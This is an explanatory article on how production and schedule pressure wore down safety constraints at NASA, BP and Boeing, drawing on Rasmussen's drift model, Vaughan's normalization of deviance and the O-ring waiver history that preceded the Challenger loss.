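# How production and schedule pressure erodes safety rules in high-hazard organizations

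## Hazardous work, its safety rules and the pressure to produce

A high-hazard organization is one whose failures can kill many people or do lasting damage, such as a space agency, an oil driller or an aircraft maker. It works under safety constraints, which are rules, limits and required checks meant to hold no matter how much time or money they take. It also works under production pressure, which is any demand to deliver more, sooner or more cheaply that competes with safety work for time, money or attention. The safety margin is the distance between the way people do the work and the point at which it fails, and the constraints exist to protect it. After several well-known disasters, investigators found that organizations had relaxed their constraints while under production pressure, sometimes years before the accident and often through signed documents.

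### Four accidents

Four cases have left unusually full records.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, with seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, where rubber seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas.

Seventeen years later, another shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back from orbit. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the physical cause was insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank during launch.

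The crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon lost control of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the rig exploded. In findings reprinted by the Yale Journal on Regulation, a national commission concluded that BP and two contractors had made identifiable mistakes and that the blowout was preventable.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other after software called MCAS pushed their noses down. Boeing had wrongly expected pilots, most of whom did not know MCAS existed, to cope with any malfunction, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

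| Accident | Date | Deaths | What failed physically | Constraint that gave way | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | January 28, 1986 | 7 | O-ring seals in a joint of the right booster | Requirement that the joint survive one failure, which NASA waived in 1983 | A flight rate beyond what staff, training and spare parts could support |
| Columbia | February 1, 2003 | 7 | Heat shield on the left wing, which foam had breached | Ban on debris from the tank; hold on the next launch, which managers did not impose after a foam strike in October 2002 | A fixed date for a space station launch |
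| Deepwater Horizon | April 20, 2010 | 11 | Cement at the bottom of the well, then the blowout preventer | Required pressure test, whose abnormal readings the crew accepted | A well behind schedule and over budget |
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 29, 2018, and March 10, 2019 | 346 | MCAS, acting on a faulty sensor | Certification rules, which Boeing met on paper by assuming that pilots would react within seconds | Competition from the Airbus A320neo |

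### Kinds of constraint, and who can lift them

The constraints in the table differ in kind, and it matters a good deal who has the power to set each one aside.

A design limit is a property that the hardware must have. The shuttle's specifications banned debris from the critical zone of the external tank because parts of the heat shield were so fragile that a lightly pressed thumbnail left a mark. Another limit required most flight systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that they could suffer a failure and still complete the mission successfully. NASA had written these limits, and its senior managers could lift them without the agreement of any outside body.

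When work must pass a test before it can continue, someone has to judge whether the result is good enough or whether another test already covers the same ground. That judgment can weaken the test without anyone cancelling it. In 1980 a committee that NASA had set up to review the shuttle's fitness to fly recommended full-scale tests of the booster joints, including firings with the propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA answered that tests already done or under way satisfied the intent of the recommendation. These tests were only recommended, but the same argument can weaken a required test. On a drilling rig, the people who run a pressure test also interpret the result, and they are waiting to start the next job.

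A hold blocks the next step until someone has dealt with a known problem. When NASA listed an event as an "In-Flight Anomaly", a named part of the agency had to resolve it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. A "launch constraint" on the boosters worked in a similar way. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed one in July 1985 after hot gas had damaged a backup O-ring in a nozzle joint, a different kind of joint from the one whose failure later destroyed Challenger. He then waived the constraint for every flight that followed. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the constraint required the project to "address" the problem at the review before each flight, by presenting data on whether the latest damage fell within past experience. The constraint had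 become an item to discuss at the review and no longer held up launches. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of this one.

Certification rules are formally the hardest kind for a producer to lift because they come from an outside regulator. A US aircraft maker cannot sell an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design, and a company that cannot comply with a rule has to petition the FAA for an exemption and argue that it would serve the public interest without harming safety. But the FAA relies on delegated certification, in which the manufacturer's own employees check compliance on the regulator's behalf. If those employees do not report problems, the manufacturer may not need an exemption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented several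 instances in which Boeing employees with this authority failed to alert the FAA to possible problems.

A waiver is a formal decision to proceed with work that does not meet a constraint. By late 1982, managers at Marshall had accepted that the booster joint's second O-ring could not be relied on as a backup once pressure had bent the joint open. They reclassified the joint as a single point of failure, which meant it no longer met the fail-safe requirement. An engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had already written a "rationale for retention", a case for keeping the part as it was. Two levels of NASA management approved a waiver, and L. Michael Weeks, an associate administrator at headquarters, signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA officials told the commission that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection.

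A waiver procedure is reasonable, since not every part of a spacecraft can have a backup and someone must decide whether to fly with the parts that have none. But waivers accumulate, and one that nobody revisits in effect replaces the rule with a looser one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, by the time of the accident, the shuttle program had listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the orbiter and its crew, and that 3,233 of them, about three-quarters, were flying on waivers. More than 36 percent of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A committee had warned NASA as early as 1988 that the process was subjective and that the written rationales seemed biased toward proving the design safe.

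### Kinds of pressure

A fixed date does the most harm when everything before it can slip. NASA planned to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that, by all accounts, this date was realistic when managers first approved it in 2001. Delays then used up the slack, but the date stayed the same, until the plan called for ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch date.

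Nature sets some deadlines. NASA planned to send two probes toward Jupiter in May 1986 using the Centaur, a booster stage full of highly volatile fuel that would ride inside the shuttle. A missed launch would mean waiting a year for the planets to line up again. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA, in the rush, left some safety improvements off the first two Centaurs that it intended to include in the later military version. After the Challenger accident, when the rush was over, NASA set aside more than $75 million for improvements to those two vehicles.

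Budget cuts can remove safety work without anyone having to argue against safety. In the decade before the Columbia accident, the shuttle program lost 40 percent of its purchasing power. NASA announced a program of safety upgrades in 2000 and then rejected or deferred nearly all of them.

Competition from a rival's product can create deadlines that a company does not control. Boeing had to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described extensive efforts at Boeing to cut costs, keep the 737 MAX on schedule and avoid slowing the production line.

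Production pressure can also create more work than the staff can handle. NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985, which already strained the system, yet it scheduled 15 for 1986 and projected 24 a year by 1990. Its two crew simulators could support only 12 to 15 flights a year. At the Kennedy Space Center, many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more, and investigators cited fatigue as a major factor in a serious liquid-oxygen incident less than five minutes before a planned lift-off in January 1986. Overload also leaves less time to learn from one flight before the next. NASA held the top-level readiness review for Challenger's last mission while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Technicians finished inspecting that shuttle's boosters four days after the review and found new O-ring damage, too late for the formal launch preparations.

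Schedule pressure can erode safety without anyone giving an order. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no outside intervention in the decision to launch, yet it devoted a chapter to pressure from the flight schedule. Perhaps for this reason, people in the same organization disagree about whether the pressure exists. Asked about the Node 2 date, several of NASA's top managers denied that there was undue pressure, while the workforce described a good deal of it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that the evidence favored the workforce. At Boeing, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported, only 47 percent of respondents to a May 2024 staff survey answered favorably to the statement that schedule pressures do not cause their team to lower its standards. Some of the other 53 percent may have given a neutral answer,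 but the result is still poor for a company five years on from two crashes. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA was still struggling to handle allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's aircraft manufacturing.

### Why a delay outweighs a lost margin

Over a long enough period, the safe organization is often also the productive one, because accidents badly disrupt output. NASA took 32 months to fly again after the Challenger accident, and a White House advisory committee put the cost of the recovery at $12 billion.

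Managers decide about one launch or one week's drilling at a time. Over so short a period, a delay has immediate and certain consequences, while a reduced safety margin may cause harm only later, or not at all.

Suppose that a shortcut adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a shuttle on each flight, and that a loss costs $12 billion. The expected cost of the shortcut is then $12 million per flight, so it is not worth taking if it saves less than that, even before counting the crew's lives. Yet a manager who took it on 100 flights in a row would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing 100 savings and no resulting loss.

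Organizations also tend to measure delay but not the loss of safety margin. NASA's shuttle and station managers briefed the agency's head every month on the days of slack left before the Node 2 launch, and that topic typically filled more than half the slides. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no adequate analysis of trends in foam loss. Managers could therefore see on a chart how many days they had given up, but could not have said how much safety margin they had given up.

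NASA's experience with shuttle spare parts suggests that an organization can put off spending even when the later cost is certain. In the mid-1980s NASA postponed buying parts to stay within its budget. Deferring $11.2 million of purchases in fiscal 1986 would have cost $11.2 million a year later and another $21.6 million the year after, about three dollars for each dollar saved. The deferrals continued for several budget cycles even though this cost was easy to calculate. Technicians ended up taking parts from other orbiters, which supplied 45 of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger needed before its last flight. Each removal and refitting risked damaging something.

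The pressure to produce affects each decision, even when everyone involved wants both output and safety. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, modeled how such decisions add up and gradually move work toward the limit of safety. But pressure does not make an accident inevitable. The Columbia investigators remarked that aggressive schedules are often a sign of a healthy institution, and many organizations meet hard deadlines without fatal accidents.

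### Two explanations

Amoral calculation is one explanation for why people who know the safety rules let them erode. On this account, managers understand that they are breaking a rule, weigh the gain against the danger and go ahead. The sociologist Diane Vaughan started out with something like this view of the Challenger disaster. She recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the commission's report had made it look like the work of "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind."

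After reading the original documents, she came to a different answer, which she called the normalization of deviance: people who repeatedly depart from a standard come to see the departures as normal and acceptable. Someone finds a small departure, examines it, and judges it tolerable. When the next flight returns safely, the departure becomes part of what everyone expects, and people compare a slightly larger one with it instead of with the original rule. Eventually they may be following every procedure and still be far outside the limits they began with.

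Production pressure fits both accounts, as a motive for calculation or as part of the surroundings in which normalization occurs. Both can fit every date and signature in the record, but they differ over what people believed when they signed. Concealment fits calculation more easily. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accused Boeing of withholding test data showing that one of its own pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure, where federal guidelines assume four. But people can also withhold a result because they have persuaded themselves that it is unimportant. Open paperwork and settled procedure, which Vaughan found at NASA, fit normalization more easily, although someone who recognizes the danger can also use procedure as cover.

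The threat of prosecution may deter a manager who is weighing gain against risk, but it will have very little effect on one who honestly believes the risk is small.

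## How pressure on cost and workload moves work toward the limit of safety

Safety researchers use the word drift for a gradual movement of practice toward the limit of safety, made of steps that each look reasonable. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, set out a model of how it happens, after several decades of research on industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He had looked at court reports on the chemical accidents at Flixborough in England and Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor explosion, and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium. He did not think that independent failures had happened to coincide in these cases. He saw "a systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident", driven by cost pressure in a competitive environment. (Competition is an odd description of a Soviet power station, but one can have production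 pressure without rivals.)

### Three boundaries and two gradients

Rasmussen pictured the possible ways of doing a job as an area enclosed by three boundaries. An organization that crosses the boundary of economic failure cannot cover its costs. If it crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload, its staff cannot or will not keep up. The boundary of functionally acceptable performance is the limit of safety. Staff who cross it may lose control of the hazardous process, and if they cannot get back in time, there is an accident. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going Solid*, call the organization's current position within this area its operating point.

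Workers have a lot of freedom within the boundaries. No instruction settles every detail of a job, and its writer usually has one task in mind, while the worker is handling several. Rasmussen claimed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and pointed out that civil servants can strike by following every rule exactly. So workers experiment with how they do the job. A mechanic tries the steps in a different order, or combines two checks into one trip. Rasmussen compared these small variations to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. On their own, they would not move the work in any particular direction.

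Two gradients give these variations a direction. Managers favor whatever costs less, and staff learn which methods take less effort. Variations that save money or effort tend to outlast those that require more, and they become the starting point for later variations. Both gradients therefore move work away from the limits people feel every day, their budget and their own fatigue, and toward the limit of safety, which they may not feel until they cross it.

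Safety campaigns push against the pressure to reduce cost and effort. Rasmussen called this a counter-gradient and thought it works only while someone keeps it up, because the opposing pressure never stops. He also expected little from adding safety margin alone, since people adapt by using the extra room. He cited research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes adapted in ways that offset the benefit. A redesign can make matters worse if it gives people less warning before they lose control, or less chance to recover.

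### How several barriers hide the loss of margin

Hazardous plants usually have several barriers, which are independent defences, any of which should prevent an accident if the others fail. These barriers also hide how close the work has come to the limit of safety. If a plant has three barriers and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed, all three will fail together once in a million times. If someone switches one off, the other two will fail together once in 10,000 times, which is a hundred times as often. Yet thousands of emergencies would probably still pass without harm, and operators might well work their whole careers without noticing any difference.

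Rasmussen concluded that barriers of this kind are likely to decay wherever cost pressure dominates. He also noticed that the safe limit for one person depends on what other people have already done. Skipping a check may be harmless while a colleague's check is still in place, but fatal if the colleague has skipped theirs for the same reason.

His example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry that capsized just outside Zeebrugge on March 6, 1987, after leaving port with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. In Rasmussen's diagram of the causes, several factors helped make the ship less stable than it should have been: the stability analysis done at the design stage, the weight of equipment added at the shipyard, trucks with excess loads, and passenger managers accepting too many passengers. Separately, operations managers had transferred the ferry to Zeebrugge,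 where the berth differed from the one at Calais, which changed the docking procedure. The diagram also includes time pressure from the same managers, their standing orders, the crew's working patterns and the crew's use of unsafe rules of thumb.

Rasmussen thought each group was trying to do its own part cheaply. The people who dealt with trucks had no reason to think about berths, and the schedulers had no reason to think about the ship's weight. An analyst can easily see afterward how their decisions combined, but Rasmussen thought that decision makers in separate departments would very likely miss it. Investigators can nearly always find somebody close to the accident who broke a written rule by following established practice, which helps explain why accident reviews so often blame human error.

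He also drew a bolder conclusion, that if some extra precaution had prevented the final mistake, another mistake would very likely have set off the accident at another time. A causal diagram cannot establish this, because it works backward from a capsized ship and so omits any savings by the same company that did no harm. It does quite convincingly support the narrower conclusion that punishing the crew would have done nothing to improve the ship's stability.

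### How long a margin lasts

Rasmussen gave no equation, so the following calculation is only an illustration with invented numbers. It uses a standard result about random motion with a steady drift. Let *d* be the safety margin, *v* the average loss of margin per month, and *s* the standard deviation of the random variation in a month. Then:

- expected time to the boundary = *d*/*v*
- variance of that time = *d*·*s*²/*v*³

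With *d* = 20, *v* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, the work reaches the boundary after 40 months on average, with a standard deviation of about 13 months. If doubling the pressure doubles the monthly loss, the average falls to 20 months and the standard deviation to about 4.5 months.

More random variation makes it more likely that work reaches the boundary early, even though it does not change the expected time. If *s* rises from 1 to 2, the expected time is still 40 months, but the chance of reaching the boundary within the first two years rises from about 7 percent to about 29 percent.

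With the same numbers, a short safety campaign achieves little. A permanent campaign that cut the monthly loss from 0.5 to 0.3 would extend the expected time from 40 months to about 67, but one that stopped after a year would add only about five months.

The weak point of this calculation is that it treats *v* as constant. Organizations react to events, sometimes by pulling back from the boundary and sometimes by taking more risks.

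### When the standard moves as well

Morrison and Wears built these reactions into a formal model of Rasmussen's picture in 2021. Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues describe and extend this model in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (2022). In the model, the organization sets a marginal boundary some way short of the limit of safety, because nobody knows exactly where that limit lies. When work crosses the marginal boundary, managers push it back. But if no accident follows, they also move the marginal boundary closer to the limit, which is much like the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

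An organization that has once delivered at lower cost without an accident also comes to treat that cost as normal, which adds to the pressure. In Rasmussen's original model, work moves toward a limit that people misjudge to varying degrees. The 2021 model adds a feedback loop in which each harmless crossing of the limit makes the next one more likely. It therefore predicts that drift can speed up after a run of good luck, even if outside budget pressure doesn't increase.

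Morrison and Wears combined cost and workload into a single pressure. Nizar and colleagues separated them again, because in shipping the two fall on different people. Managers ashore control the budget, and some save money by sailing without a third mate. The remaining officers then work longer hours, look for shortcuts, and often keep quiet about them. The researchers simulated ten years of operation 100 times for each of two cases. Accidents averaged 8.6 per run when managers could not see what crews were really doing, and 5.0 when they could.

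In the simulation, the same budget pressure can produce quite different accident rates, depending on whether the people applying it know about the shortcuts. These rates are not estimates for real ships, because the quantities in the simulation are assumptions in arbitrary units and the paper did not test them against data from a fleet.

### Overload as a cause in its own right

In Rasmussen's model, a heavy workload is dangerous because people look for ways to reduce it. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models a more direct danger, in which a crew with adequate rules and training has too many things to deal with at once.

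They began with the worst accident in their set of cases. On March 27, 1977, a bomb attack closed the airport at Las Palmas, and two Boeing 747s diverted to Tenerife. The KLM crew was close to its legal limit on duty time. The runway was narrow for a 747, cloud was drifting across it, and messages from the control tower were garbled. None of these problems was particularly new to experienced pilots, but as they piled up, the crew communicated less clearly and lost track of the wider situation. The captain then began his takeoff without clearance and hit the Pan Am aircraft hidden in the cloud. The collision killed 583 people. In this account, overload led to the captain's rule violation within a single afternoon.

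In the model, unexpected demands arrive at some rate and join a stock of pending interruptions, which the crew has to clear. Rudolph and Repenning counted them in mental steps, so that an aircraft with a serious fault adds more to the stock than a routine call. They defined stress as the speed at which the crew would need to work, divided by its normal speed:

stress = (interruptions pending ÷ desired time to clear them) ÷ normal rate of clearing them

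If a crew normally clears 10 interruptions a minute and wants to clear all pending ones within a minute, 10 pending interruptions give a stress of 1, and 20 give a stress of 2. Moderate stress makes people work faster, which reduces the number pending. Past a certain level of stress, they overlook things and make mistakes, so they clear fewer. The unresolved interruptions remain pending and add to the stress, which slows the crew further.

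This produces a tipping point. When Rudolph and Repenning doubled the rate of arrivals for one minute, the simulated crew sped up, cleared the backlog and went back to normal. When they raised the rate by 120 percent for the same time, the crew briefly sped up and then collapsed, and it did not recover even long after arrivals had returned to their usual level. Uneven demand could have the same effect. The crew coped when arrivals averaged 10 a minute with a standard deviation of 1, but when the standard deviation was 2, a surge after about an hour made it collapse.

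Rasmussen would look for trouble in practices that have loosened over months or years. In this model, a crew can fail in minutes with no loosening beforehand, and its average workload is a poor guide to the danger. The remedy also differs. Showing people where the limit lies would not help much once they are too busy to look. Spare capacity would help, because the gap between normal operation and the tipping point shrinks as a crew nears its maximum output, where any small disturbance is enough to cause failure. Experience may mislead the crew, since a bit more effort has always worked before.

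The model rests on the Yerkes–Dodson law, which says that performance first rises and then falls as stress increases. The law comes from experiments in which mice ran a maze under electric shocks of different strengths, and critics dispute how widely it applies. Rudolph and Repenning defend its use for urgent tasks that last minutes or at most a few hours, but applying it to a year of deferred inspections would be hard to justify. The two models can still be combined, because years of staff cuts, of the kind that Rasmussen's cost gradient encourages, leave a crew with less spare capacity on a day when several things go wrong.

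### Practical drift and drift into failure

Work may drift away from safety rules even without cost pressure. Scott Snook's theory of practical drift, published in 2000, starts from the poor fit between central rules and local work. *The Anatomy of Drift*, from Maritime Safety Innovation Lab, explains that in this theory local units adapt the rules to suit their own surroundings and so depart from the central design. Snook developed the theory from a 1994 case in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people.

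Local adaptations can work well for years, as long as the units seldom depend on one another. They become dangerous when the units suddenly have to act together and each assumes that the others still follow the original rules. Snook's theory predicts trouble where units have to coordinate, and drift even in organizations with comfortable budgets. More money would not correct this drift, but frequent joint exercises might, because units would discover how much their practices had diverged. The Zeebrugge ferry disaster fits both theories to some extent, because the departments were saving money and knew little about each other's work.

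Sidney Dekker's 2011 theory of drift into failure is closer to Rasmussen's model, and Maritime Safety Innovation Lab notes that Dekker has compared the two himself. In both, scarcity and competition create the pressure, and the organization moves in small steps. Dekker puts more weight on the regulators and safety departments that are supposed to stop drift. They work under pressures of their own and may contribute to it, for example by approving each small step because it differs so little from the last. If he is right, another layer of approval may do little good, and a complete set of signatures is weak evidence that work is safe. The theory is hard to test, because when the protective bodies can also count as causes, it is difficult to describe an accident that would not fit.

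### Finding the boundary before an accident

A similar complaint applies to Rasmussen's model. Nizar and colleagues accept that an organization does not know where its safety boundary is until it has an accident, and Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) gives this uncertainty as the reason Rasmussen's diagram has a second, perceived boundary. But if only an accident reveals the boundary, then saying that an organization drifted to it may just mean that it had an accident. A company that cut costs for twenty years without an accident would never count as evidence against the model.

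Rasmussen thought that how to find the boundaries of safe operation depends on the kind of work. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot wait to learn from meltdowns, so they have to calculate in advance which barriers must work and how often each may fail. The staff can then check those assumptions, which in effect define the boundary, one by one while the plant is running. This is a good approach for a plant with well-understood hazards, provided that the analysis is right. For less structured work, he conceded, finding the boundaries was "still a research issue".

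Cook and Rasmussen rely on the marginal boundary instead. When work crosses it without causing harm, the result is a near miss, an event that could have ended in an accident, and the organization learns from it. But in the 2021 model, this same boundary moves outward after each harmless crossing, so the method works only if someone keeps it in place.

Managers can also learn from the people who do the work. Brooker (2014) proposes feeding operators' reports continuously into the decisions that set the operating point, so that managers can sense the boundary without waiting for major accidents and investigations. In health care, *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* makes a similar case for listening to patients. Both ideas seem sensible, but they depend on candor, which the ships' crews in Nizar and colleagues' account often lacked.

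*Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal* treats it as long accepted that measures based on bad outcomes, such as accident counts, cannot capture the true state of a changing system, and adds that good early indicators are still hard to find. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, describes why they are hard to find in software operations. Many useful signals there are shares of a total, so when one rises another has to fall, and a monitoring tool can flag a safe trade-off as growing risk. Engineers also change the software so often that a model of its normal behavior goes out of date before a rare failure occurs.

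In the earlier calculation, *v* is often easier to observe than *d*. An organization can count the checks it has dropped and the staff it has cut, and so learn that its margin is shrinking without knowing how much is left. This answers part of the objection, because a claim that the margin is shrinking can be shown to be wrong before any accident happens, although it can't be used to predict when one will happen.

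Some researchers also disagree about whether people should know where the boundary is. Lando, Henriqson and Rodrigues, in *Ethical outcomes in research*, worry that safety indicators encourage organizations to move closer to limits that nobody really knows. Rasmussen thought that working close to a known boundary could be safer than demanding a large margin, which pressure would erode unpredictably. Much depends on how well the boundary has been measured. A pilot can fly fairly close to a stall speed that engineers have measured, but a hospital that has only guessed how few nurses it can manage with has no measured limit to follow.

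## How O-ring damage became an accepted flight risk before Challenger

The original limit for the shuttle's booster joints was clear, as neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. Yet by January 1986 inspectors had found burning, heat marks or escaped gas at the seals after 14 of 24 flights, according to a table compiled by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The memos, test results and testimony the commission collected make it possible to trace almost step by step how this damage became an accepted risk.

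### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Crews assembled each booster from four steel segments at the launch site, so engineers called the joints between segments field joints. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every joint behind a layer of heat-resistant putty. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the first ring, the primary, into the gap and seal it. The secondary ring was a backup. Thiokol had adapted the design from the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which had only one ring in each joint but used tightly fitting insulation to keep most of the gas away from it. NASA had picked Thiokol in 1973 mainly because it was the cheapest, although its evaluators ranked the company last of four bidders on design and development.

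In a 1977 test, engineers pumped water into a booster case at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The steel held. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that the two sides of the joint would press together, but they bent apart by as much as 0.052 inch. This meant the O-rings would lose compression in the first milliseconds after ignition, when they had to seal. Thiokol's engineers doubted this would cause much trouble and scheduled no further tests of the gap.

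Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disagreed. In October 1977, Leon Ray wrote that making no change to the design was "unacceptable" and recommended reshaping the joint. He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief, John Miller, signed and sent to superiors in January 1978 and January 1979. In the first, he warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". In the second, he added that the secondary ring could come completely off its sealing surface, and that Thiokol was not meeting a contract requirement to show that each high-pressure seal worked. The commission found no reply to either memo. In February 1979, Ray took the data to two O-ring manufacturers. People at one of them thought NASA was using the ring for more than its makers had intended, but NASA did not change the design.

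The contract required a seal that tests could verify, but NASA accepted one that would probably work. In November 1980 it listed the joint as Criticality 1R, the category for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle but which have a backup. NASA noted in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once pressure in the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program at the time of the accident, told the commission that he would have classified a part with that description as Criticality 1, which means it has no backup.

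### The first burned ring, and the backup that stayed in people's minds

After the second shuttle flight, STS-2, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring in the right booster to a depth of 0.053 inch. The design allowed no erosion. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the readiness reviews for the third flight, which launched the following March. The rule against gas reaching the O-rings had lapsed without a waiver or any recorded decision to lift it.

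NASA next stopped counting on the backup O-ring, and this time it documented the change, so that officially it now relied on a single ring. Marshall's managers, who had come to accept Ray's view, changed the joint's classification to Criticality 1 in December 1982, and NASA issued a waiver in March 1983.

Many of the people involved still believed the joint had two working seals. Glynn Lunney, the program manager who had approved the waiver, told the commission he had assumed both seals would work except when manufacturing tolerances combined in the worst possible way. William Rogers, who chaired the commission, said this sounded almost contradictory. The Thiokol engineer who wrote the case for keeping the joint said he had thought it was already classified 1R again because of his test data. Documents at both organizations still listed the joint as 1R long after the change.

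This confusion gave reviewers two ways to justify accepting the risk. They could point to the secondary ring when a primary burned, or to the waiver, which had already accepted a single seal, when someone doubted the secondary. People used both arguments on the night before Challenger's launch.

### A limit calculated from the damage

Damage was rare for two years. After the tenth flight, in February 1984, inspectors found O-ring erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers thought that small holes in the putty focused a jet of gas on one spot of the ring, and calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch cut out of it still held against 3,000 pounds per square inch. Marshall concluded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches", and headquarters approved the next flight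 on that basis.

The standard had changed from no erosion to less erosion than a ring had survived in a laboratory test. The calculated worst case was 0.005 inch, or about 5 percent, below the erosion in that test. In his testimony, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, instead compared the worst damage seen in a field joint, 0.053 inch, with a later test in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inch missing, and called this a factor of two and a half. Both calculations are correct, but Mulloy measured the margin from the worst damage seen so far rather than the worst the engineers thought could happen.

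A safety test of the joints was causing some of the O-ring damage that each review had to excuse. Before each flight, technicians pumped gas between the two rings to check for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hide a badly seated ring, so NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 psi to 200. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty. Field joints showed damage after one of the first nine flights, when the pressure was mostly low, and after six of the next 15. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 and then to 88. Mulloy and Brian Russell of Thiokol both told the commission they had understood the connection. They had a reason to keep the test, though, because a ring that never seats is more dangerous than one that burns a little.

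In April 1984, headquarters asked Marshall for a formal review of the joints. Thiokol sent a plan in May, and the final answer came 15 months later, after eight more flights.

### 1985: cold weather and a launch constraint

The fifteenth flight, in January 1985, launched with its joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest so far. Gas got past the primary rings in field joints on both boosters, and for the first time heat marked a secondary ring. Engineers called this blow-by, and it worried them more than a burned spot on a ring that had already sealed, because the gas was eroding the ring before it had sealed the joint. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the parts, said the grease between the rings was black like coal.

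In February, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight might well have it too. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". The analysis was 18 pages long at Marshall, but headquarters received only a single chart. The chart left out temperature and listed redundancy as one reason to accept the risk, although NASA had removed the joint from its list of redundant parts more than two years earlier.

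Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100 degrees the ring stayed in contact, and at 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real booster, the secondary ring had a good chance of sealing only in the first 0.17 second or so after ignition.

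The nozzle joint damage that led Mulloy to impose his launch constraint came to light in June. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inch and had never sealed. The engineers' model had predicted a maximum loss of 0.090 inch, which they had since revised down to 0.070. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had not also put a constraint on the field joints, given that the same kind of analysis had just failed so badly. He answered that the old leak test, at 100 psi, had missed a faulty ring, and that testing at 200 psi would prevent a repeat. This was a reasonable explanation for one bad ring, but it also meant that nobody had to reconsider the field joints.

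Under Marshall's 1980 definition, a launch constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had good grounds to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy instead asked whether the latest damage fell within past experience, which made earlier damage a reason to fly when under the definition it was a reason not to. He waived the constraint for each of the six flights before Challenger's last, and the commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any readiness briefing.

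By then the engineers were putting their fears in writing. On July 31, Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that a similar failure in a field joint could cost lives, and asked for a dedicated team. Thiokol set one up, but in October Robert Ebeling, a manager who worked with it, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that colleagues were delaying the team's work by every possible means. Thiokol and Marshall had already given headquarters a full history of the damage on August 19. In that presentation they called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but judged it safe to keep flying.

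In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem, though nobody had solved it. Russell had written the internal request, and when Rogers asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old items off the list. On January 23, 1986, Marshall's tracking system showed the problem as closed, an entry Mulloy called an error. Because of that entry, the last launch review had no open constraint to discuss, and Challenger flew on January 28 without even a recorded waiver.

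### How each acceptance moved the standard

In Vaughan's account, the normalization of deviance before Challenger was a repeating cycle: a signal of danger, official acknowledgement, an engineering review, acceptance of the risk, and another launch.

The months after the tenth flight fit her description closely. The signal was burned rings, which Thiokol acknowledged in a problem report. The review produced the figures of 0.090 and 0.095 inch, headquarters accepted the risk, and the eleventh flight returned with heat damage too. A year later, the readiness briefing for another mission cited the eleventh flight's review as its authority. By then the reviewers were relying on an earlier acceptance, and few had any reason to re-examine the design.

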